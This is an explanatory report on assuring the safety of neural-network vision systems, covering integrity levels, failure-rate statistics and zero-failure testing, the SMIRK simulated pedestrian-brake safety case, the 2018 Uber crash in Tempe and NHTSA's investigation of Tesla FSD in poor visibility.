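# Safety assurance of neural-network vision in cars, medicine, rail, aviation and space

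## What safety assurance asks for, and why learned vision is hard to assure

Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system's risk is acceptable in its intended use. Engineers assured the safety of railway signals, aircraft controls and medical devices long before such systems had learned components. Many now contain a deep neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values that training fits to labelled examples. Such a network can serve as the system's perception function, the part that turns camera images into statements about the world, such as "there is a person ahead". Established assurance methods are poorly suited to learned perception functions.

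One example illustrates the basic terms. A driverless vehicle has a front camera and a neural network that must detect a person in the vehicle's path so that a controller can apply the brakes.

### From hazard to safety case

Assurance begins with hazards, the situations that could lead to harm. The main hazard here is that the vehicle keeps moving towards a person. Another is needless hard braking, which may make passengers fall. Each hazard carries a risk, usually described as exposure multiplied by severity (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*). A vehicle moving slowly around a fenced depot and one crossing a town at 50 km/h could both hit someone, but the risk is much greater in the town.

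The risk determines how strict the development and the evidence must be. Engineers express this strictness as an integrity level: a safety integrity level (SIL) in rail and industry, an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) in cars, and a development assurance level (DAL) in aviation. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) treats the control system as a black box when setting this level. The level depends on the consequences of faulty behaviour and on whether anything else can limit the harm, so it is the same whether the box contains relays, a program or a neural network. In their view, an assistance system that a human can always override normally needs no SIL, while autonomous driving needs one.

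Many fields also set a tolerable hazard rate, which is the highest rate of dangerous failures they accept, usually expressed per hour. In civil aviation, for example, a failure with only minor effects may have a probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*). The more severe the effects, the lower the permitted rate and the higher the assurance level.

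These judgements hold only under stated conditions, which make up the operational design domain (ODD). For the example vehicle, the ODD might be private roads, daylight, no more than light rain and a top speed of 30 km/h. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) describes how an analysis of the hazards within the ODD leads to requirements on perception, including a detection range and limits on uncertainty and timing. The vehicle's developers might require the network to detect a standing or walking person at 40 metres within half a second. The safety case combines all of this into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use and environment.

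### Where the chain from requirement to code breaks

In conventional software, each claim in a safety case rests on a chain from hazard to requirement, design, code and test. For example, if a vehicle must not start while a door is open, an engineer can list the states of the door sensor, point to the lines of code that block the motor, and test every state. If a test fails, the engineer can find the faulty line, correct it and repeat the tests. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, builds on this pattern. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that the standard assumes complete safety requirements for each component, because the safety case has to trace the implementation's behaviour back to the hazards.

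The same paper raises the question "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Nobody can write a rule in terms of pixels, and even in words it is unclear whether the rule covers a wheelchair user, a child on a sledge, or someone half hidden behind a mattress they are carrying. Developers can add each case as they think of it, but they cannot know when the list is complete. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) suggests that "person" may capture the intent better than "pedestrian", but treats an unambiguous definition as an open problem.

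Developers can write measurable requirements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives one for pedestrian detection: every bounding box, the rectangle that the network draws around a detected person, may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. A tester can check this, but if it were the only requirement, a network that draws no boxes would satisfy it. The guidance warns of a "semantic gap" between what people intend and the explicit requirements they develop and test against.

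Training data take the place of the missing specification. The developers collect thousands of images, mark the people in them, and train a network to reproduce the marks. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes the training data as an implicit specification that lacks mathematical precision. Anything missing from the data will also be missing from the network's behaviour. The introduction to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report, states that a model is incorrect if its training data leave out important cases. Successful training does not count as verification either, because it only fits the network to the examples it was trained on.

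The last link, from an error to its cause in the code, also fails. A neural network's code is short and mostly multiplies and adds, and it can be correct even when the network fails to detect a person. The network's behavior depends on its learned values, which nobody can read as rules. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that evaluation therefore consists mostly of statistical tests of a black box. They add that two networks with equal scores can have quite different weaknesses.

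Statistical tests still need a target, which must come from the safety requirements. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues found in *The missing link* (2021) that safety cases for automated driving stated requirements for the whole vehicle, while proposals for learned components dealt only with the component, and the argument connecting the two was missing. Practitioners had trouble with the same step. One engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said that precise specifications for all functions were hard to get and that the team used some high-level metrics instead.

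### Random failures, systematic failures and learned errors

Safety engineers sort failures into two kinds and control each differently. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) reproduces the standard definitions from IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems. A random hardware failure results from degradation, such as a corroding connector or an ageing capacitor, and occurs at an unpredictable time. "Random" has a narrower meaning here than in statistics. Across many similar parts, these failures occur at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can measure and combine with other rates.

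A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a mistake in the specification or the program, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures will remove it. IEC 61508 classes every failure that is not a random hardware failure as systematic, so all software failures are systematic and are not given a failure rate. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes the established remedy of developing software with increasingly rigorous techniques as the required SIL rises. Aviation does the same, and *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes its software standard, DO-178C, as saying that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures".

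Suppose the network misses a woman in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge. By the definitions, this is a systematic failure. No part has worn out, and if the network's learned values no longer change, it will miss her every time it receives the identical image. A second copy would miss her too, so duplication, a common defence against random hardware failure, would not help.

Engineers usually take measures against systematic failures so that they can neglect them compared with random ones, as Schäbe (2025) explains in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*. This does not quite work for a neural network, because even one developed with every care gets some share of its images wrong, and its developers know this from their tests before they release it. They can retrain it on pictures of dark coats, but Abrecht and colleagues caution that extra data for one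 group of cases may alter performance on others.

The share of wrong answers does look like a failure rate, and Pai shows how to define it as one:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all possible images x. The first factor, 1(x), is 1 if the network is wrong on that image and 0 if it is right. The second, P(x), is the probability that the image turns up in use. The network completely determines the first factor, and all the randomness comes from what passes in front of the camera. The rate therefore depends on the setting as well as the network, and it can change between summer and winter without any change to the software.

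Specialists disagree about how to use such a number. Braband, of the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, would count it toward the allowed rate of dangerous random failures, because learned models are statistical models. Pai likewise puts insufficient network performance alongside hardware failures in a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure, and acknowledges that this departs from conventional practice. Khlaaf argues that the failures of machine-learning models are too novel and unpredictable for the kind of quantification that engineers apply to control and instrumentation systems. The calculated rate also depends heavily on P(x), so it is reliable only if the test images represent what the camera will capture in use. Developers may be able to show this in a closed depot, but it is much harder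 to show on public roads.

Automotive engineers call the weakness behind such errors a functional insufficiency, meaning that a function works as built but is not good enough for some situations. ISO 21448, the car standard on the subject, sets out a sequence that Abrecht and colleagues apply to neural networks. A triggering condition activates the insufficiency, the network gives a wrong output, and the vehicle may behave dangerously. In one of their examples, the trigger is an unfamiliar road sign that orders drivers to stop. If the network fails to recognise it, the vehicle may drive on. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also means stop, the output is wrong but no hazard follows.

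### Measuring a network's errors

A false negative occurs when the system misses something that is present, and a false positive occurs when it reports something that is absent. If testers give the network 1,000 images with a person and 10,000 without, it might miss 100 of the people and raise false alarms on 200 of the empty images. Its sensitivity, which machine-learning engineers usually call recall, is the share of real cases it finds, in this example 90%. Its specificity is the share of empty images it correctly reports as empty, here 98%. Most networks attach a confidence score to each detection, and the developers set the threshold above which a detection counts. With a lower threshold, the network finds more people but also raises more false alarms.

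Both figures are averages, so they can hide the errors that matter most. Missing a person five metres ahead counts the same as missing one at the far end of the street. Abrecht and colleagues therefore call for measures that account for each object's relevance to the driving task.

Confidence scores are useful only if they are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often detections are correct. For example, about 90% of detections with a score of 0.9 should be correct. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, note that modern networks tend to be over-confident. They also describe failures of robustness, the ability to keep giving correct answers when the image is degraded, such as by dust, raindrops or squashed insects on the lens.

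Out-of-distribution inputs are a harder problem. They are unlike the inputs used to train the network, so its test results may not hold for them. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of these, the output was a digit with a score between 0.95 and 1. Such inputs can also occur inside the ODD. For example, electric scooters appeared on city streets, within the stated conditions of many driving systems, but many of the image collections used for training did not include them.

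A runtime monitor is a separate check that runs alongside the network and rejects inputs or outputs that appear unreliable. The system can then go to a safe state, which for the example vehicle is a controlled stop. The correct answer is not available during operation, so a monitor has to rely on indirect signs. Cheng and colleagues list disagreement with another sensor, conflict with physical laws, inconsistency from one image to the next, and unusual activity inside the network. The check must also be quick. At 50 km/h and ten images a second, a vehicle covers about 1.4 metres per image, so it travels about seven metres if the monitor needs five images to detect that the network has missed a person.

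### How much testing a low failure rate needs

If a system's internal workings can't prove that it is safe, the remaining option is to run it for a long time and count failures. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes tests that end with no failures as a well-established way to demonstrate reliability. A short calculation shows how much such a test proves.

Let p be the unknown probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean record unlikely, so the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record has a probability of only 5%:

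(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly equal to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. Drug regulators also use it to set the upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has suffered, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If the system detects all of 1,000 dummies moved into the test vehicle's path, its developers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 3 in 1,000.

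For a rate per hour, each hour counts as one trial. To show a rate below 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, the developers need 3/n = 10⁻⁷, so n is 30 million failure-free hours. Running day and night, one vehicle would take about 3,400 years and a fleet of 1,000 would take almost three and a half years. According to Braband and Schäbe, relying on operating experience alone requires 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. They remark that such totals are hard to accumulate in practice.

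A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the hours needed from 30 million to 47 million. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work by Littlewood and Wright in favour of counting the failure even after the fault is fixed, on the cautious assumption that the fix changed nothing, though developers will naturally want to discount it. Retraining a network adds a further difficulty, because the retrained network is a different function and the old version's hours are, strictly, evidence about the old version.

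The rule also holds only if the trials resemble real use, someone notices every failure, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the next. Camera tests easily violate these conditions. A thousand consecutive video images of one man crossing one road are much closer to one trial than to a thousand. Statisticians have worked on weakening the independence condition. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), for example, derives cautious confidence bounds for possibly correlated tests and applies them to nuclear protection systems and to safety subsystems in automated vehicles.

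In an aircraft system that Pai analyses, the risk of missing a sign depends heavily on whether errors in successive images are independent. The system uses a network to look for No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis. It examines twelve successive images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The probability of missing a sign altogether must stay below 2 in 10,000. If each image is an independent trial, a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten is good enough, because the probability of seven or more misses in twelve is then about 5 in 100,000. Pai calculates that some 26,400 independent samples would be enough to test for an error rate of one in ten, with a safety margin, which is manageable for a single project. But if glare spoils all twelve images whenever it spoils one, the probability of missing the sign is one in ten, 500 times the permitted value,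 even though the network's score on single images is the same.

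## Driving: a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake

Pedestrian emergency braking is a driver-assistance function that applies a car's brakes when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. SMIRK is an open-source version that runs only in a driving simulator. The research institute RISE and several Swedish engineering companies developed it in a two-year project and published the code, the images and the safety case for the part that recognises pedestrians. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) believe the safety case is the first complete and fully open one for a learned component of a driver-assistance system. They stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

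### The road, the network and the safety cage

The developers chose a very small ODD. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings and open green fields on both sides. It is daytime, the weather is clear and there is no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The pedestrian must be upright, not sitting or lying on the road. A human drives the car, and SMIRK can only brake. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), which describes the project at an early stage, presents this as a first version, with later ones to follow.

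The simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC, provides the road, the car, a radar and a forward-facing camera. If the radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds at current speeds and directions, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a freely available object-detection network with about 7.5 million parameters. The developers trained it from scratch to find pedestrians. It draws a box around each person it detects, and SMIRK ignores boxes with a confidence score below 0.448.

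A detection must then pass the safety cage, a runtime monitor meant to stop the car from braking for things that are not people. Its main part is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image to about 3% of its size and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder learned to do this on the training images, so it should reconstruct familiar figures well and unfamiliar objects badly. If the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, the cage rejects the detection. The cage also applies simple rules, such as that pedestrians are on the ground. SMIRK brakes with full force for any detection that passes.

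The developers first fed the autoencoder whole camera images. Its error rose clearly at nightfall or in heavy fog, but a cone on the road changed too little of the image to have a clear effect. They then fed it only the contents of the detection box, stretched to the average proportions of a pedestrian. Even then, the autoencoder could not reliably separate people from cylinders at close range, so the cage checks only objects at least 10 metres away. Once the cage has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting that object whatever later images show.

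### Two standards and a method

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken radar or a programming mistake in the brake controller. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) places functional insufficiencies, such as a network's failure to detect a pedestrian, under ISO 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality").

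Under ISO 21448, developers analyse the risk of each hazardous scenario and look for the conditions that trigger it. They test the known scenarios, then search for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the function and repeat the process. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but leaves out deliberate attacks, and so does SMIRK's safety case.

Under ISO 21448, each company decides how to collect evidence about a neural network and how to argue that the evidence is sufficient. SMIRK's developers used AMLAS for this, the University of York's method for assuring machine-learning components. AMLAS has six stages, each ending in a written argument that links claims to evidence. Together the stages require 34 documents, data sets and other items. The York researchers ran a workshop for the SMIRK team but took no part in the project. Borg and colleagues believe theirs was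 the first complete use of the method by outsiders.

### Six stages, from the hazard to the test track

In the first stage, developers decide which of the system's safety requirements fall to the learned component. SMIRK's one top-level requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. At a workshop with all the project partners, the team identified two ways SMIRK could violate it. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the person may die, but the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes for nothing, which the developers call ghost braking, the result can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The team assigned both hazards to the pedestrian recognition component.

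The second stage turns the hazards into requirements that a tester can check. For the missed pedestrian, the component must identify people in all valid scenarios once the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. At 70 km/h the car covers about 78 metres in that time, which fits the 80-metre range in the numerical targets:

- The component must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
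- It may miss no more than 7% within 50 metres.
- In 99% of all sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.
- It must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position and process at least ten images a second.

To limit ghost braking, the developers allowed at most one false positive per 1,000 images. They also required the component to work for any upright pose, size and appearance.

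The 93% comes from an example requirement in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. An earlier study of monitors for neural networks inspired the 7%. The developers checked in a feasibility study and later tests that the 93% was workable for SMIRK, but they did not calculate either figure from a tolerable hazard rate. AMLAS does not supply such a rate, because it takes the acceptable risk as an input from the wider safety process. This is the weakest part of SMIRK's argument, because showing in tests that the network misses fewer than 7% of pedestrians does not establish that a 7% miss rate is safe.

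The third stage concerns data. The simulator offered eight human figures: six adults in casual, business casual or business clothes, a boy, and a male construction worker. The developers sent each figure through 616 scenarios that varied in walking speed, direction and distance. They also moved five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, across the road. The mix of men, women and children roughly matches that of pedestrians killed in Sweden, with a somewhat larger share of women to reduce a possible gender bias.

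Willers and colleagues had warned that a network's test results look too good when the test images resemble the training images, as neighbouring video frames do. SMIRK's developers addressed this by using different pedestrian figures in each data set. They trained the network on two men and a woman in casual or office clothes, used another man and woman only in their internal tests, and kept a businesswoman, a boy and a construction worker for the final verification.

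Training and internal testing make up the fourth stage. The developers set the confidence threshold so that the network produced one false positive per 1,000 images on data held back from training. The only non-human object in those images was a cylinder. On the internal test images, which contained cones and spheres, the false-positive rate within 80 metres was four times as high.

For the fifth stage, verification, AMLAS requires test data that the developers could not access, and sufficient independence between the people who build the model and those who check it. Engineers from Infotiv, a partner company that did not help develop the network, led the verification. They tested the network on 208,884 new images, with and without the safety cage.

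In the last stage, the developers tested the component in the complete simulated car. Their list of distances, speeds, directions and figures allowed 2,430 combinations. They selected 25 so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once, and added 13 scenarios with simple shapes. They also repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK never braked for a shape, and in all 25 pedestrian scenarios it braked as soon as the predicted time to collision fell below four seconds.

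The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios. In one, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second, and braking barely reduced its speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres a second before the impact. Both count as passed, because the requirement is to brake when a collision is imminent, and SMIRK did so.

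### What the safety cage cost

The verification results depend on how testers decide that a detection is correct. SMIRK's testers compared the network's box with the true box by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover, and counted a detection as correct if the result was at least 0.5. If the network finds a person but draws the box much too small, the test records a false positive, even though braking would be the right response. Borg and colleagues report that newcomers found this hard to grasp and that the team needed considerable time to agree on what the figures meant.

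Within 50 metres, the network missed 165 pedestrians, or 0.2%, well under the limit of 7%. But within 80 metres it produced 330 false positives in 158,066 images, about twice the permitted rate. The developers relied on the safety cage to bring this rate within the limit. The cage rejected all the simple shapes and left 23 false positives, well below the number allowed.

However, the cage also rejected people. The table gives the misses in Borg and colleagues' published verification data as percentages of the images that contain a pedestrian.

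| Verification images | Images with a pedestrian | Misses, network alone | Misses, with safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 m | 87,012 | 165 (0.2%) | 2,927 (3.4%) |
| 50 to 80 m | 65,174 | 45 (0.1%) | 45 (0.1%) |
| Beyond 80 m | 50,526 | 4,045 (8.0%) | 4,045 (8.0%) |
| Businesswoman | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Boy | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |

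Most of the misses are of the boy, but nearly all of these occur beyond 80 metres, where SMIRK is not required to work. Borg and colleagues analysed the images of the boy separately because they were the most troublesome part of the data, and found that SMIRK missed him in only 0.8% of the images where he was within 50 metres.

The construction worker is a more serious problem. The cage added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of these showed him. The autoencoder probably rebuilt him badly because nobody in the training images wore work clothes. All three figures went through the same scenarios, so about 29,000 of the images within 50 metres should show him. On that estimate, SMIRK with its cage missed him in about 9% of them, above the 7% limit. The verification team applied the limit to all pedestrians together and to the boy, and concluded that SMIRK met every requirement. The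 project's log of known weaknesses lists distant children, people at the edge of the image and the autoencoder's poor results at close range, but not the construction worker.

In the complete simulated car, SMIRK braked in time in all four original scenarios with the construction worker. This is somewhat reassuring, but four successes are weak evidence about an error that affects roughly one image in eleven. The rule that a rejected object stays rejected makes the error more dangerous, because a single bad image can disable the emergency brake for that person for the rest of the encounter.

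The target for five-image sequences is also unclear. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the results tables use a limit of 3%. The network alone met both limits, at 0.13%. With the cage, the figure rose to 2.3%, which meets only the 3% limit.

The hazard analysis gives a reason to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. If SMIRK misses someone, the driver is in the same position as in a car without it, whereas ghost braking creates a new danger. This reasoning depends on having a driver, because in a driverless vehicle nobody would be there to brake for the construction worker.

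### How far the argument reaches

Borg and colleagues conclude that even a very restricted operational design domain requires a large safety case. They produced 34 items of evidence and 185 GB of images and annotations for one pedestrian on an empty road in good weather. Every additional condition, such as rain, darkness or a second pedestrian, would need its own requirements, data and tests.

Borg and colleagues describe the safety case as complete, and it does contain everything that AMLAS prescribes, but this does not establish that it covers everything that could go wrong. Willers and colleagues had listed nine safety concerns about deep learning in perception, including rare critical situations and changes in the world after training. Borg and colleagues cite them as saying that it is still an open question how to tell when a safety case covers such a concern well enough. SMIRK's argument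 was evaluated in project workshops and by the journal's reviewers, who are not safety assessors deciding whether a car may go on the road.

The evidence is also narrower than the number of images suggests. The 208,884 verification images come from fewer than 1,900 short scenarios, which use three human figures in total. They therefore test whether SMIRK recognises people regardless of their appearance on only three figures, and the safety cage had trouble with one of them.

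The developers acknowledge further limits of the simulator. Little in its scenes varies except the clouds, and objects appear only when a script places them. The network was therefore trained on very few examples of anything other than pedestrians, whereas a real camera would constantly capture bushes, signposts and shadows. The developers gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every simple shape the same spherical one, and they accept that more elaborate signatures might have changed the results. Some of them had found in earlier work that very similar scenarios can have quite different outcomes in two simulators.

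AMLAS requires developers to show that the test environment is representative of the one in which the system will operate. SMIRK meets this condition almost automatically, because it is meant to operate only in the simulator. The developers of a real car would have to show that simulated pedestrians are a fair substitute for real ones, and would also need evidence from the road, including crashes. Borg and colleagues expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to a real vehicle, but not its data or deployment tests, and they did not study the transfer systematically.

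Although the brake was only simulated, the industrial partners were concerned about liability and very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest they were responsible for the system. The project therefore removed most of the information about who had contributed what, and Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens the validity of their work.

### What changed after SMIRK

When the SMIRK team wrote its safety case, ISO 21448 was still a draft, and the car industry had no standard of its own for AI. In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full standard, and it applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It focuses on machine learning but does not go into the details of particular methods such as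 deep neural networks.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that developers are meant to use the specification together with the two older standards. In a car with a system like SMIRK, PAS 8800 would guide work on the network itself, from its requirements and data to its training and tests.

Developers have to derive the safety requirements for their particular AI system, such as a limit on how many pedestrians a network may miss, because PAS 8800 does not set them. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended starting points, which include the safety requirements already assigned to the AI system, a definition of its possible inputs, and weaknesses found in operation.

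The first of these starting points is often missing. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It adds that this has not been done for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves under certain conditions. SMIRK's developers therefore could not have used PAS 8800 to determine whether 7% was the right number. The specification may soon change, as ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026.

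Some recent work addresses the missing step. Pai, whose aircraft example appeared in the previous section, derives an error rate for the network from the permitted failure rate of the whole system. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) examines how many misses in a row lead to a crash. In its example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle, and a tracker stores the positions of objects from earlier images. The tracker loses the stopped vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a collision, so a run of 14 misses is dangerous while isolated misses are harmless. SMIRK's 7% limit does not distinguish isolated misses from long runs, and its five-image requirement does so only partly.

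*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a simulated braking system much like SMIRK, with a learned pedestrian detector and a conventional brake controller. It specifies assumptions about visibility and pedestrians' appearance separately, alongside the safety requirements and the components. Doing the same for SMIRK might have drawn attention to the missing work clothes before the final tests.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error, which the original method does not focus on. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that few tools exist to automate managing AMLAS evidence or writing the safety case. This is a considerable burden because AMLAS requires 34 items for a single component.

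SMIRK's network only finds pedestrians in images. Some newer driving systems use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a single network that takes in camera images and instructions in ordinary language and produces driving actions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) includes SMIRK in its survey of earlier work and argues that existing safety cases for learned driving systems do not address hazards that arise from a user's instructions. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles and finds the solutions in ISO 21448 and PAS 8800 incomplete for them, for example on response delays.

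SMIRK's argument also applies to one fixed network, which its developers trained themselves and can keep unchanged. A company that builds on another firm's model may not have that control. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that suppliers can update such models without notice. They propose safety cases that developers revise as new test results and operating data arrive.

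## Driving: evidence from crashes and fleet mileage

SMIRK's developers accepted some missed pedestrians partly because a driver would still be there to brake. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a driver, who did not brake until after the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs. The account below follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

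### Six seconds in Tempe

The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting and no crosswalk nearby. It carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away.

The software then predicted her path from her earlier positions and a typical goal for the type of object it had assigned her. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, it predicted continued travel along that lane. It labelled any object it could not identify "other", gave it no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, as if it had just appeared.

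| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
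| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

She was walking across the road the whole time. At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her to the right, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

Like SMIRK's developers, Uber's engineers worried about ghost braking, so when their software recognised an emergency, it waited one second before braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator during that second. It then braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

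The software also limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its increase to 5 m/s² each second. Reaching full braking would therefore have taken 1.4 seconds, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, even braking at once within these limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 55 km/h. After the crash, Uber let deceleration build up four times as fast, which by the same calculation would have reduced the impact speed to below 40 km/h.

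The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it, and she looked down again six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start reacting in time to prevent the collision.

### Separating the perception error from the design errors

The system detected an object early enough to stop and tracked it until the impact, but never recognised it as a pedestrian. A test that checked only whether the sensors had found something in the road would have missed this perception error.

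Uber designed the software to discard an object's history when its label changed, so an unstable label led to a wrong prediction. Uber also left crossing away from a crosswalk out of the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. The software could still predict such a crossing from someone's movement, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. Uber could have foreseen this gap, because it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers and they met them routinely. The gap was also within the ODD, because Uber allowed testing on city streets at night.

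The Volvo had its own emergency brake that could have compensated for these errors, but Uber switched it off in self-driving mode because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

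About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one. It filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It also observed that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. A safety case that relies on a human to catch the network's errors therefore also needs evidence of how reliably the human catches them.

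Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when its label changes, allows for jaywalking and brakes without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation, a later version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. That version contained many changes, so the result does not show how much each one contributed.

### Tesla's cameras in fog and glare

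The Tempe crash happened in conditions that Uber had approved for testing. An investigation of Tesla by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, concerns what happens when visibility becomes too poor for the system. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. It uses only cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

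NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and had moved the case to an engineering analysis, the second stage of a defect investigation, which can lead to a recall. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In every crash that NHTSA learned of through Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

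Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

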